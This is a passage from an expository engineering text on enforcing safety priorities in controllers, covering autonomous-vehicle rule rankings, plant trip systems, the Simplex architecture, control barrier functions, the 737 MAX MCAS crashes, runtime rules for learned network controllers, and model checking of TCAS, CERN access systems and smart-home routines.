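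The starting plan broke the limits on braking and comfort. The final plan met the first three limits and exceeded the comfort limit by 0.40, down from 0.60. The method found this plan within 22 milliseconds and took about 50 milliseconds in total.

These times leave out the time for about 370 evaluations, each covering all 200 situations, so they don't show that the method is fast enough for a real car. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network would usually replace the simulator in practice, but the guarantee doesn't yet cover the network's errors. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on how quickly risk changes, which was estimated from samples in the test. The merging test covered a single situation and didn't compare the method with any other.

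The thresholds were also quite loose. The "three-second" rule allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of situations, so a plan could pass with gaps of about one second in those situations. The collision rule allowed vehicles to overlap by an average of 1.5 cm in the worst ten of the 200 situations, so a plan could pass if the cars overlapped by 15 cm in one situation and not at all in the others. A small allowance may be reasonable in a simulation, but a reader who saw only the ranking would not expect it.

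### Who sets the order

Someone has to choose these rankings, weights and thresholds. Chipkin notes that the developer usually assigns BACnet's levels. The building's owner can then limit who uses them. According to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, users can command or release only the levels their access rights cover. This stops a caretaker from overriding a smoke alarm, but it doesn't ensure that the developer gave the alarm the right level.

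Censi and colleagues argue that the most important priorities, especially on safety and liability, "should not be up to engineers". They want national or global rules that follow an informed public debate, with manufacturers deciding the rest. In one of their tests, the choice of priorities changed which vehicle the car would hit. The planning software received false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder.

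The second ranking benefits the manufacturer because it reduces the company's liability. People in either vehicle might prefer the first. The second also helps other drivers, who can plan more easily around a car that doesn't swerve into their lane. An engineer has no special authority to decide between these reasons.

Public debate may not produce a clear answer either. Wongpiromsarn cites research that found people disagree about the best way to drive. The number of decisions is also large. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. That makes 19,900 pairs of rules, far too many to debate one by one. The researchers would sort the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves a manageable 66 pairs of groups, but the rules within each group would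 still need an order or weights.

The fire service and the town's elected council are better placed than the programmer to rank the water tower's reserve above the bill. They may find it harder to decide what to do about an overheating motor, because running the pump to restore the reserve may destroy the motor and leave the town with no pump. The town might accept that risk during a fire but probably wouldn't on a quiet evening. One fixed order of priorities can't cover both cases, so the specification would need a separate order for each and a reliable way to tell the controller that there is a fire.

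### When rules stay unranked

Leaving rules unranked is useful while people are still discussing them, and it gives designers freedom where the order doesn't matter. But a controller has to act, and if two options are acceptable and neither is better, the software may take the first one it finds. The search order then sets a priority that nobody chose.

The usual solution is to complete the ranking before the controller runs. Wongpiromsarn relies on the fact that any rulebook can be extended to a full order that keeps its existing priorities, and that the best plan under the full order is also among the best under the original. This makes the choice predictable, but it doesn't make one completion better than another. If the options differ in ways that people care about, somebody should choose the completion and record why.

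Completing the ranking matters more when a controller replans while it moves. The original obstacle example also has a lowest-ranked rule on path length and a longer path that also crosses the line. The short crossing is better than the long one, but squeezing past is unranked against both. A car that accepted any new plan not worse than its current one could switch from the short crossing to squeezing past, and then to the long crossing. Neither switch violates the ranking, but the car ends up with a worse plan than it started with. A complete ranking prevents this. If some rules are left unranked against each other, the car can avoid the problem by keeping its current plan until it finds a strictly better one.

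## Enforcing priorities while the system runs

A priority has no effect if the program that contains it crashes or the gauge it relies on sticks. Engineers therefore often enforce the most important limits with a *protective layer*, a separate controller that can override the ordinary one. The ordinary controller can then be complicated, or even wrong, without breaking those limits, as long as the protective layer works.

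### The safety system of a process plant

In a chemical plant, this layer is a *safety instrumented system*. Suppose an ordinary controller keeps a reactor at the temperature where production is cheapest. The safety system also measures the temperature, and if it rises above a fixed limit, the system trips, meaning that it shuts off the feed.

HSE wants protective systems to be independent enough that one fault can't disable both them and the ordinary controller. For the reactor, that means separate equipment from measurement to action:

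- Its own sensor. If both systems use one thermometer and it sticks at a low reading, the ordinary controller keeps heating and the safety system never trips.
- Its own logic. If both programs run on one computer, a crash stops both.
- Its own actuator. If the feed valve jams open, a trip command to the same valve changes nothing. HSE notes that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip, and that a valve made for regulating flow may not shut it off properly.

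A rough calculation shows how much it matters that the safety system is independent of the controller. HSE doesn't accept a claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose the reactor's controller fails dangerously at that rate, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred when it has to act. If the failures are independent, the reactor overheats about once in 1,140 years. If instead the two systems share a sensor that causes a tenth of the controller's failures, each of those failures also disables the safety system. The reactor then overheats about once in 105 years, or 11 times as often.

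Systems can also share less obvious dependencies, such as a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance crew. If a technician calibrates both thermometers with the same faulty instrument, both will give wrong readings. HSE recommends using different technologies or manufacturers where a plant relies on several protective systems.

Staff have to test a safety valve because it may stay open for years, and nobody would notice if it had seized. If the valve seizes once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, each fault lasts about six months before they find it, and the valve is out of order 1 percent of the time. If they test it every five years, it is out of order 5 percent of the time.

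HSE also says a trip shouldn't reset itself unless engineers have justified the automatic reset, because somebody should find out what went wrong before the plant restarts. The low-frequency lock on the trains around London would have qualified for that exception.

An independent safety system doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A stirrer's shaft can turn at normal speed after its blades have fallen off, so HSE recommends measuring the shaft's torque rather than its speed.

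### The Simplex architecture

Many safety systems only have to shut equipment down, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its protective layer has to keep it flying. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design for such cases, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms and get the safety of one with the features of the other.

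Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One program sorts a list quickly, but nobody has managed to prove it correct. A second program is slow but proven correct. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

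Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. The Simplex architecture checks something easier:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If the simple, trusted controller could still recover from that state, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch rejects the command and hands control to the trusted controller.

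The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the trusted controller can recover. Inside it, the advanced controller may do anything, even if its actions turn out to be wasteful or odd. The advanced controller doesn't have to be a computer. Sha's examples include a hospital patient who gives himself painkillers by pressing a button on a pump. The pump has to remain safe however often he presses it.

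Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives the best performance. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

### When the switch has to act

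A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how to work out the recoverable region. The trusted controller does only one thing, which is to brake. At speed v and with deceleration a, the car travels v²/2a before it stops. During the reaction time r, before the brakes take hold, it travels another vr. At 20 metres a second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, it needs

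20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

A switch that waited until the gap was exactly 50 metres could still be too late, because it checks the gap only at intervals. In the time t until the next check, the advanced controller may accelerate at a rate b. The switch can leave it in charge only if the gap d satisfies

d ≥ vt + bt²/2 + v′r + v′²/2a, where v′ = v + bt

The first two terms are the distance the car may cover before the next check, and the last two are the distance it would then need to stop. The table uses an acceleration b of 2 m/s².

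| Time between checks | Braking | Gap at which the switch must act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² (dry road) | 52.9 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² (dry road) | 80.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 93.7 m |

If the engineers assumed a dry road and the road is wet, the switch acts at 52.9 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h. The trusted controller works correctly, but the recoverable region is wrong. Assuming the worst road all year round would prevent this but would cause many unnecessary stops.

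The switch also needs a condition for handing control back. The threshold for handing back has to differ from the threshold for taking over, as with the pump's start and stop levels, or the controllers may alternate many times a minute.

Sha lists three things engineers must verify about the whole arrangement. Faults in the advanced software must not corrupt the switch or the trusted controller, the trusted controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite any fault the designers have planned for. All three concern independence, though the two controllers may share one vehicle and one set of brakes.

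Recent work applies the design to controllers that use AI. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing the backup controller set no deadline for returning the system to safety and don't optimize for the largest possible safe operating region. A small region keeps the system safe, but the backup takes over so often that the owner gets little benefit from the advanced controller.

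### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, even when a small change would be enough. A *control barrier function* lets a controller change the command only as much as safety requires. In *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the idea to work by the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s.

The designer first writes a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For the water tower, h can be the volume minus the fire reserve, V − 300. The controller may then choose any command u that satisfies

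dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes under the command u. The function α sets how fast the margin may shrink. It is zero when the margin is zero and rises with the margin, so the margin may shrink quickly when the system is far from the limit but must not shrink at all when the system is at the limit. If a disturbance pushes the state past the limit, the right side becomes positive, so the command has to bring the system back.

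Suppose the tower has a variable-speed pump that delivers u cubic metres an hour, while the town draws 60. If α(h) is 0.5 × h, the condition is

u − 60 ≥ −0.5 × (V − 300)

With 1,000 m³ in the tower, the right side is −350, and the pump may stay off (u = 0). The condition allows this down to 420 m³, below which the pump has to run. It must deliver at least 10 m³ an hour at 400 m³ and at least 60 m³ an hour, the rate at which the town uses water, at 300 m³.

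A filter then picks the allowed command closest to the one that the ordinary controller wants:

choose u to minimise (u − wanted u)², subject to the condition above

During expensive hours, the requested pump output is zero. The filter does not change this until 15:40, when the volume falls to 420 m³, and then it slowly raises the output. At 22:00 the tower holds about 305 m³, and the pump has delivered about 265 m³ at the day price. An on-off rule that starts the pump at 300 m³ and stops it at 350 m³ would deliver almost the same amount at that price, but it would start the pump repeatedly.

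The same method works for following another car. Ames and colleagues use

h = D − τv

where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. If τ is 2 seconds, a car at 20 metres a second has to keep 40 metres away. The driver's chosen speed is a goal that the controller may miss, while the gap is a constraint. Their formula gives the goal a slack variable, a number that measures how far the controller misses it and adds to the cost. The safety condition has no slack.

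Some limits can't be turned directly into barriers. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but at 20 metres a second no brake can stop it in time. Ames and colleagues therefore describe building h from a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking. For each state, h is the smallest margin to the limit that would occur if the backup started now. For the car, that is the gap left after stopping, d − v²/2a, ignoring reaction time. This gives the same recoverable region as the Simplex architecture, but the filter starts slowing the car gently before it reaches the edge of that region.

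### When two limits cannot both be met

When a system has several limits, sometimes no command can meet them all. Suppose the tower's motor is hot, and a second limit restricts pumping to 40 m³ an hour until it cools. If the tower holds 320 m³, the fire reserve requires pumping at least 50 m³ an hour, so the filter has no solution. The software will still do something, perhaps send zero or repeat its last command. If nobody has decided what it should do, its default behavior determines which limit takes priority.

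Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show how to find such conflicts before the system runs. For systems with linear equations and limits, they group the limits that push the same input up or down. Each group gives a highest lower bound and a lowest upper bound, and the filter has a solution if

the larger of the lower bounds ≤ the smaller of the upper bounds

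with the actuator's own range included. The condition applies directly when the groups are independent and the actuator can serve each one separately. A standard optimisation method can then check every state in a region at once, and choose values for α that avoid conflicts if such values exist.

Sometimes no value of α removes the conflict. At 320 m³, a larger α would let the pump run more slowly and remove the conflict for a while. But at 300 m³ the margin is zero, so keeping the reserve requires pumping 60 m³ an hour whatever α is, and the motor is allowed to deliver only 40. Mousavi and colleagues' method also identifies conflicts of this kind. The town has to buy a bigger pump, change one of the limits or rank them by priority.

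One way to rank the limits is to give each a slack variable and a weight. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) does this, giving more important limits larger weights. In the tower at 320 m³, the two limits are 10 m³ an hour apart. If the filter minimises the sum of the weighted squares of the two violations, and this sum outweighs the price of power, equal weights give an output of 45 m³ an hour, which breaks each limit by 5. If the reserve limit, which matters more, has nine times the weight, the output is 49. This still breaks the reserve limit by 1, and no finite weight brings the output to exactly 50.

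*Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (2023) instead relaxes only the less important limits. For the tower, that means running the pump at 50 and accepting the risk to the motor. If there are several lower-priority limits, their order still has to be set by weights or a series of steps. The paper found that the robot's behaviour was sensitive to the weights, and proposes choosing them by testing samples.

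A later paper, *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), tested a ranked filter on a robot arm near three obstacles. It used 18 safety limits, one for each pairing of an obstacle with one of six arm segments. An ordinary filter sometimes let the arm touch obstacles, including high-priority ones. The ranked filter always kept the arm clear of the top-priority obstacle but relaxed the limits for the other two. If one of those lower-priority obstacles is a person's hand, the ranking makes the arm more dangerous to that person.

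### The protective layer has one goal too

A protective layer is usually a rule with one goal too, so it can harm whatever it doesn't measure. The overvoltage relays in Spain, the data centres' switch to backup power and Cruise's post-collision rule all caused problems of this kind. Similarly, a car that brakes for an obstacle ahead may be hit by a lorry close behind it. A protective layer can do more damage than an ordinary rule because it is designed to override everything else.

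The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was designed to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high relative to the airflow. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as stall protection, but it acted much like a protective layer. If the measured angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

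On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to the final report that Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published a year later, the automated flight-control system MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and that one read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

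MCAS activated repeatedly because of its reset condition. It stopped when a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, but five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it could start again if the sensor reading was still high. With a faulty sensor, the reading stayed high. The software limited each activation but not their combined effect.

That limit had also grown during development. MCAS was first meant for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, where the same effect takes more movement, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Relying on a single sensor might have been tolerable at 0.6 degrees, but the same fault could do much more harm at 2.5, so the whole function needed a new hazard analysis.

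MCAS had no rule for yielding permanently to the pilots. In earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS bypassed this because it was meant to work when a pilot might be pulling back. Pilots could disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two switches, and a crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. But Boeing's manuals didn't describe MCAS, and the crew of Flight 610 didn't use the switches. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew used the switches, but they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at high speed and turned the power back on. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

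The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including faulty calibration and poor maintenance records, so MCAS was not the only cause. A broken sensor is also a component failure, but the specification determined what effect a broken sensor could have. Boeing's revised version of MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column.

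When two sensors disagree, there is no way to tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. Boeing could accept this because switching MCAS off is fairly safe in ordinary flight. Switching off a reactor's safety system is not safe when the reactor may be overheating, so the system typically has three sensors and acts when two agree.

A rule that always lets pilots override the controller could also cause deaths. Aviation Today (1999) describes how an Airbus responds when a pilot pulls the side stick fully back to avoid hitting the ground. The aircraft pitches up to the best angle, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust, while keeping within structural limits. It loses less height than it would under manual control, and in most such accidents about 100 feet would determine whether people survived. Some pilots objected that they might need to override the protection after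 an upset, for example in severe wake turbulence. Each side was probably right about the emergency it had in mind. MCAS would at least have needed to yield to the pilots when its own sensors disagreed, because there was then less reason to trust it than to trust them.

### Fire pumps

Electric motors normally have overload protection, which disconnects a motor before excess current overheats it. The US National Electrical Code makes an exception for fire pumps, which feed a building's sprinklers and hoses. It omits the usual overload protection for their motors and requires the devices that protect the supply to carry the current of a stalled motor indefinitely. The motor may therefore run until it destroys itself, which is acceptable if the pump delivers water for another ten minutes while people leave the building.

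Even with this exception, NFPA 20, the American standard for fire pumps, requires the circuit breaker in the pump's controller to open on a short circuit, and within 8 to 20 seconds if the rotor is stuck. A stuck pump moves no water, so leaving it connected wouldn't help fight the fire and might start another.

The fire-pump rule answers the question about the water tower's overheating motor only if the pump is used just for fires. A fire pump runs only during fires and tests, so its controller can put the building first without having to detect a fire. During a test, someone nearby can stop the pump by hand. The tower's pump also supplies the town every night, so a town that wanted the fire-pump rule would do better to buy a second pump.

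The code also states which loss is acceptable. Otherwise, an electrician who found a fire pump without overload protection might think it was a mistake and add some.

### Explicit rules around learned controllers

Some controllers now learn from experience instead of following rules that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which earn the highest reward, a numerical score. These controllers often do better on average than hand-written ones, but nobody can read their rules to see when they might fail.

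*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes REGUARD, a system that protects such controllers with a layer of readable rules. REGUARD works on three programs. Sage decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, Pensieve chooses the picture quality of streamed video, and Park distributes jobs among servers.

REGUARD first searches for network conditions that maximise the learned controller's *regret*. This is the difference between its score and the best score that a set of reference methods, mostly conventional hand-designed ones, reaches under the same conditions. Searching for the lowest score alone would mostly find broken networks in which every controller fails. In one case, the network had plenty of capacity but occasionally lost packets. An established method called BBR kept sending at nearly full speed,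 while Sage backed off and achieved 94 percent less.

REGUARD then compares the two controllers' decisions step by step. It labels risky states "back off" or "push harder" and turns the labels into if-then rules with thresholds. During operation, a matching rule changes the controller's action by a limited amount or restricts its choice. If no rule matches, the action stays the same. Engineers can repeat the search against the protected controller and learn a new set of rules from all the cases found so far.

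| Controller | Gap in normal conditions | Gap in the worst conditions found | Share removed by the first rules | Gap after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85.0% | 1.24 |

(For Park, the paper gives the gap before the three rounds as 33.5 percent in one place and 43.5 in another.)

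The rules also revealed a simple flaw in Park. When a few large jobs arrived before a stream of small ones, Park sent 97.3 percent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. One of the learned rules flags a small job as risky when slow Server 1 has a backlog and fast Server 9 has room. An engineer can read that rule and see what it corrects, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

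Retraining the controllers on difficult cases was a poor substitute for REGUARD's rules. In normal conditions, retraining widened the gap by up to 24 percent for Pensieve and 81 percent for Park, and made it about 15 times as large for Sage, while the rules reduced it by 19 to 36 percent. The rules also added little delay. With them, Sage used about half of its 10-millisecond limit for each decision, up from 41 percent without them.

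The rules protected less evenly against unfamiliar conditions. On difficult cases from Indago, another search method, the first rules removed only 22 percent of the gap for Pensieve and 36 percent for Park. Hè and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the worst case they find can be from the true worst case, but the bound depends on how good the search and the reference methods are, and it doesn't guarantee that the rules will work in a state the search never reached. A control barrier function offers a stronger guarantee, but it requires the system's equations, and none exist for Sage on a real network.

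REGUARD's rules can also protect only what the score measures. For Sage, the score weights the delivery rate at 0.60, delay at 0.25 and lost packets at 0.15. Hè and colleagues leave fairness between users sharing a link to future work, and in their tests each controller ran on its own emulated link. A rule that makes Sage send faster after a packet loss could therefore raise its score while slowing down everyone else on a shared link.

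## Checking a rule set by formal verification

REGUARD's rules come without a guarantee for unfamiliar states. *Formal verification* can provide one, though only for a mathematical model of a system. It either proves that a property holds in every state the model can reach or produces a case where the property fails. One common method, *model checking*, automatically searches every reachable state for one that breaks the property. Testing can't replace this search. *PLCverif* (2022), a paper on a model checker for industrial controllers, points out that even automated tests cover only some of the possible cases.

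### The water tower in hourly steps

In a simple model of the water tower, a *state* consists of the hour, the volume of water and whether the pump will run for the next hour. Suppose the controller reads the gauge every hour, on the hour. Over the next hour, the volume falls by 60 m³ if the pump is off and rises by 190 m³ if it is on, up to the tower's limit of 1,000 m³. The first state is 06:00, 1,000 m³, pump off.

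The checker then works through the model:

1. It puts the first state on a list.
2. It takes a state from the list and tests the property.
3. It works out every state that could come next and adds the new ones to the list.
4. It stops when a state breaks the property or when the list is empty.

If a state breaks the property, the checker prints the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. If the checker runs out of states to check without finding a violation, the property holds everywhere in the model.

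The property to check is that the volume is always at least 300 m³. The original rules fail after 12 steps, when the volume falls from 340 m³ at 17:00 to 280 m³ at 18:00. Starting the pump at 300 m³ in expensive hours also fails at 18:00, because the volume is still 340 m³ at 17:00 and the pump stays off for another hour. The table shows the volume for four versions of Rule 2.

| Start and stop levels | 17:00 | 18:00 | 19:00 | 20:00 | 21:00 | 22:00 | Result |
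|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 150 | 340 | **280** | 220 | 160 | 100 | 290 | Fails |
| 300 and 350 | 340 | **280** | 470 | 410 | 350 | 290 | Fails |
| 340 and 390 | 340 | 530 | 470 | 410 | 350 | **290** | Fails |
| 360 and 410 | 340 | 530 | 470 | 410 | 350 | 540 | Passes |

An engineer who traced the tower by hand might well have accepted a start level of 340 m³, because the pump starts in time at 17:00. The failure comes five hours later. After the pump's first run, the volume falls to 350 m³ at 21:00, just above the start level, so the pump stays off for an hour too long.

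With a start level of 360 m³, the pump is off only when the tower holds more than 360 m³, and the tower can't lose more than 60 m³ before the next reading. The model returns to its first state after 24 steps, so the search is complete.

The right start level depends on how often the controller reads the gauge. If it reads every six minutes, the tower loses only 6 m³ between readings, and a start level of 306 m³ is enough. The hourly model can also overstate how much water is in the tower. Under the original rules, the model runs the pump for the whole hour from 21:00 and shows 290 m³ at 22:00, but the real pump would stop after 16 minutes, leaving about 106 m³.

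### Writing the properties in temporal logic

A model checker needs its properties in a precise language. *Temporal logic* adds symbols for time to the ordinary symbols for "and", "or" and "not". Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, explain a version called computation tree logic, in which the tower's property is

AG (volume ≥ 300)

A means "on every path", where a path is an endless sequence of states that the model could go through. G means "in every state along the path".

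The tower's model has only one path because the town always draws the same amount. If the town may draw anything from 40 to 80 m³ in an hour, the model has many paths, and A requires the property to hold on all of them. A start level of 360 m³ then fails, because a volume of 370 m³ can drop to 290 m³ before the next reading, but a start level of 380 m³ passes.

The logic can also state an operational priority:

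AG ((volume ≤ 360 ∧ expensive) → pump on)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The property requires the pump to run whenever the reserve and the electricity bill conflict. The original rules break this property at 17:00, an hour before the reserve is short.

Both properties would also hold for a controller that never stopped the pump. To rule that out, the engineers can state the goal as well:

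AG ((volume > 410 ∧ expensive) → ¬ pump on)

where ¬ means "not". The rules with levels of 360 and 410 satisfy all three properties.

The symbol E means "on some path", and F means "in some state along the path". AG EF restart means that the system can get from any reachable state to one in which it restarts. A model of the trains around London with the newer software would pass this check only if it included the technician with the laptop. It would then pass however long the technician took to arrive, because F sets no deadline.

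### Why the number of states explodes

With whole-number volumes, the tower's model has 24 × 1,001 × 2 = 48,048 possible states. A rule with no memory adds none, because it only changes which state comes next. A latch doubles the number, because the checker has to cover every state with the latch both set and clear. Ten latches turn 48,048 states into 49 million, and twenty into 50 billion. Timers and counters add even more. This growth is called the *state explosion problem*.

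One remedy is to handle many states at once. A single formula such as "volume above 360 and price expensive" can represent thousands of states, and the checker finds every state that can follow from them in one operation. The programs that Chan and colleagues describe store such formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, which are usually compact, although their size can depend heavily on the order in which the diagram lists the variables.

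Another remedy is to use a *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The checker writes out k steps of the controller as conditions and adds the condition that the property fails. The solver then looks for a solution. If there is none, the property holds for those k steps but may still fail later. For example, a check of the tower's first 12 steps would pass a start level of 340, even though the property fails at step 16. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on a newer verification tool, notes that the default method in CERN's checker PLCverif has this limit. PLCverif also offers methods that can prove a property for any number of cycles.

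*Abstraction* removes detail that the property doesn't need. For the tower with levels of 360 and 410, three ranges of volume are enough:

- Above 360 m³, the pump may be off, but one hour can't take the volume below 300.
- From 300 to 360 m³, the pump always runs, so the volume rises.
- Below 300 m³, the property fails, but neither of the other ranges leads here.

Because the argument doesn't depend on the hour or the exact volume, it holds for any timetable of prices and any starting volume of at least 300 m³. An abstraction can also be too coarse. If a single range covered everything above 300 m³, the checker would treat 310 m³ and 900 m³ as the same and report a failure that can't happen.

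### The requirements for TCAS II

TCAS II, the version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system that issues resolution advisories, was an early large test case for these methods. Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson checked its written requirements for contradictions with a tool that compared the conditions of rules that had the same trigger but led to different results, instead of searching through the system's states. In an early draft, some rules let the system, under identical conditions, either raise or lower its sensitivity level, which sets the amount of protected airspace around the aircraft.

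Chan and colleagues then translated a large part of the requirements, mainly from a draft of March 1993, into a model with 227 yes-or-no variables. The model had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ possible states, of which at least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ were reachable. The checker took less than seven minutes for each reported property on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory. It found the same contradictions in the early draft that Heimdahl and Leveson had found, and showed that a later draft was free of them.

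The verification also found a contradiction that nobody seems to have known about. In the counterexample, TCAS advises a descent, then a faster descent, and then reverses to a climb because the situation has changed. TCAS would then tell the pilots to climb while the display showed a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet a minute. Each output followed its own rules, but the display's rules did not cover this reversal correctly.

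Another property was that TCAS never advises a faster descent below 1,450 feet above the ground. This property failed because one condition mistakenly had > instead of ≤. The researchers had already noticed the error while translating the requirements by hand, so part of the benefit came from writing them down precisely.

Some counterexamples were false alarms. One arose because the simplified model of the other aircraft allowed a reversal that the full requirements prohibit, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected the model. All of these results concern drafts, and Chan and colleagues had no access to later versions, so their work doesn't show that any aircraft flew with the contradictory display.

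### Personnel protection at CERN and GSI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has to keep people away from its accelerators while beams are running. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, used PLCverif on the system that does this for the Super Proton Synchrotron. The accelerator has 16 access zones, and their PLCs all run the same program with different settings. The engineers wanted the program to be safe under every setting, including ones they might need later.

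The design document contained 106 formulas for 29 program modules, in a standard form. The output is 0 if one condition is true, 1 if only a second condition is true, and otherwise unchanged. This form includes a ranking, because 0 takes precedence when both conditions are true. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires anyone who writes a table of when to set and reset an output to either ensure that the conditions can't be true together or state which one has priority.

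Fernández and colleagues describe three results in detail:

| What the property covered | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a zone as safe only if its doors and handles are safe | 41 seconds for 16 checks | Passed |
| Conditions for switching to beam mode | 93 seconds | Failed: the formula lacked a variable |
| Conditions for releasing an access key | 147 seconds | Failed: the program lacked variables |

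The module in the top row has about 5.0 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations of settings and inputs, far too many to test one by one. The engineers corrected the key-release program before the system went into service. Some other modules were too large for PLCverif to check.

A failed check shows only that the program and the formula don't match. People still have to work out which one is wrong. The beam-mode formula was missing a variable that the program handled, so the check revealed a gap in the specification. If the program had left out the same variable, the check would have passed.

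According to slides from CERN, engineers found a similar mixture of specification problems and program bugs when they checked a safety program that protects people and equipment at test benches for superconducting magnets. The program had 2,000 lines of code and 240 yes-or-no inputs. The engineers wrote about 30 checks, which took one to two minutes each.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe a larger project, the access system of a particle accelerator at GSI, a research centre in Germany. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another verified it. To the researchers' knowledge, no organisation had trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical PLC project before. They corrected the differences they found between the program and the formal requirements until the two fully matched.

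The program used ready-made functions whose code Siemens hides, so the verification team wrote its own versions, based on the documentation and on simulations, and checked them against the simulated behaviour. If a Siemens function behaves differently from the team's version in a case nobody simulated, the proof doesn't cover that case. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that the verification software may contain bugs too. They say the process greatly increases confidence in the program but doesn't entirely rule out errors.

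### From single apps to whole homes

Smart homes are harder to check in one respect, because nobody designs the whole set of rules. Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues point out that residents install separate apps, and that conflicts between these apps can lock the door during a fire.

Two checkers from 2018 showed how much combinations of apps matter. Soteria, by Berkay Celik, Patrick McDaniel and Gang Tan, tested 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps broke a property on their own, and combinations of apps produced eleven violations that no app produced alone. The other, IoTSan, found 147 vulnerabilities in 76 home set-ups. *TAPInspector* (2021) translates residents' rules into input for an existing model checker. One of the properties it checks is "when no one is at home, the electric blanket should not be turned on".

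A later tool, TapChecker, uses a solver to compare rules two at a time. Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*, show why pairs are not enough. Their example has one safety clause, that whenever the outdoor camera is on, the porch light or the floodlight must be on too. It also has three routines, which are short lists of commands:

1. At 8 pm, turn on the camera, lock the door and turn on the porch light.
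2. At 1 am, turn off the porch light.
3. After ten minutes without movement, turn off the floodlight.

| Routines that have run | Camera | Porch light | Floodlight | Can the clause still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | On | Off | Not set | Yes, if the floodlight is on |
| 1 and 3 | On | On | Off | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Not set | Off | Off | Yes, if the camera is off |
| 1, 2 and 3 | On | Off | Off | No |

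Each pair of routines leaves at least one way to satisfy the clause, so checking pairs finds no conflict. But with all three routines in the same home, the camera may be filming in the dark at 1 am. Checking groups of three would catch this, but a clause that mentions four devices could need groups of four.

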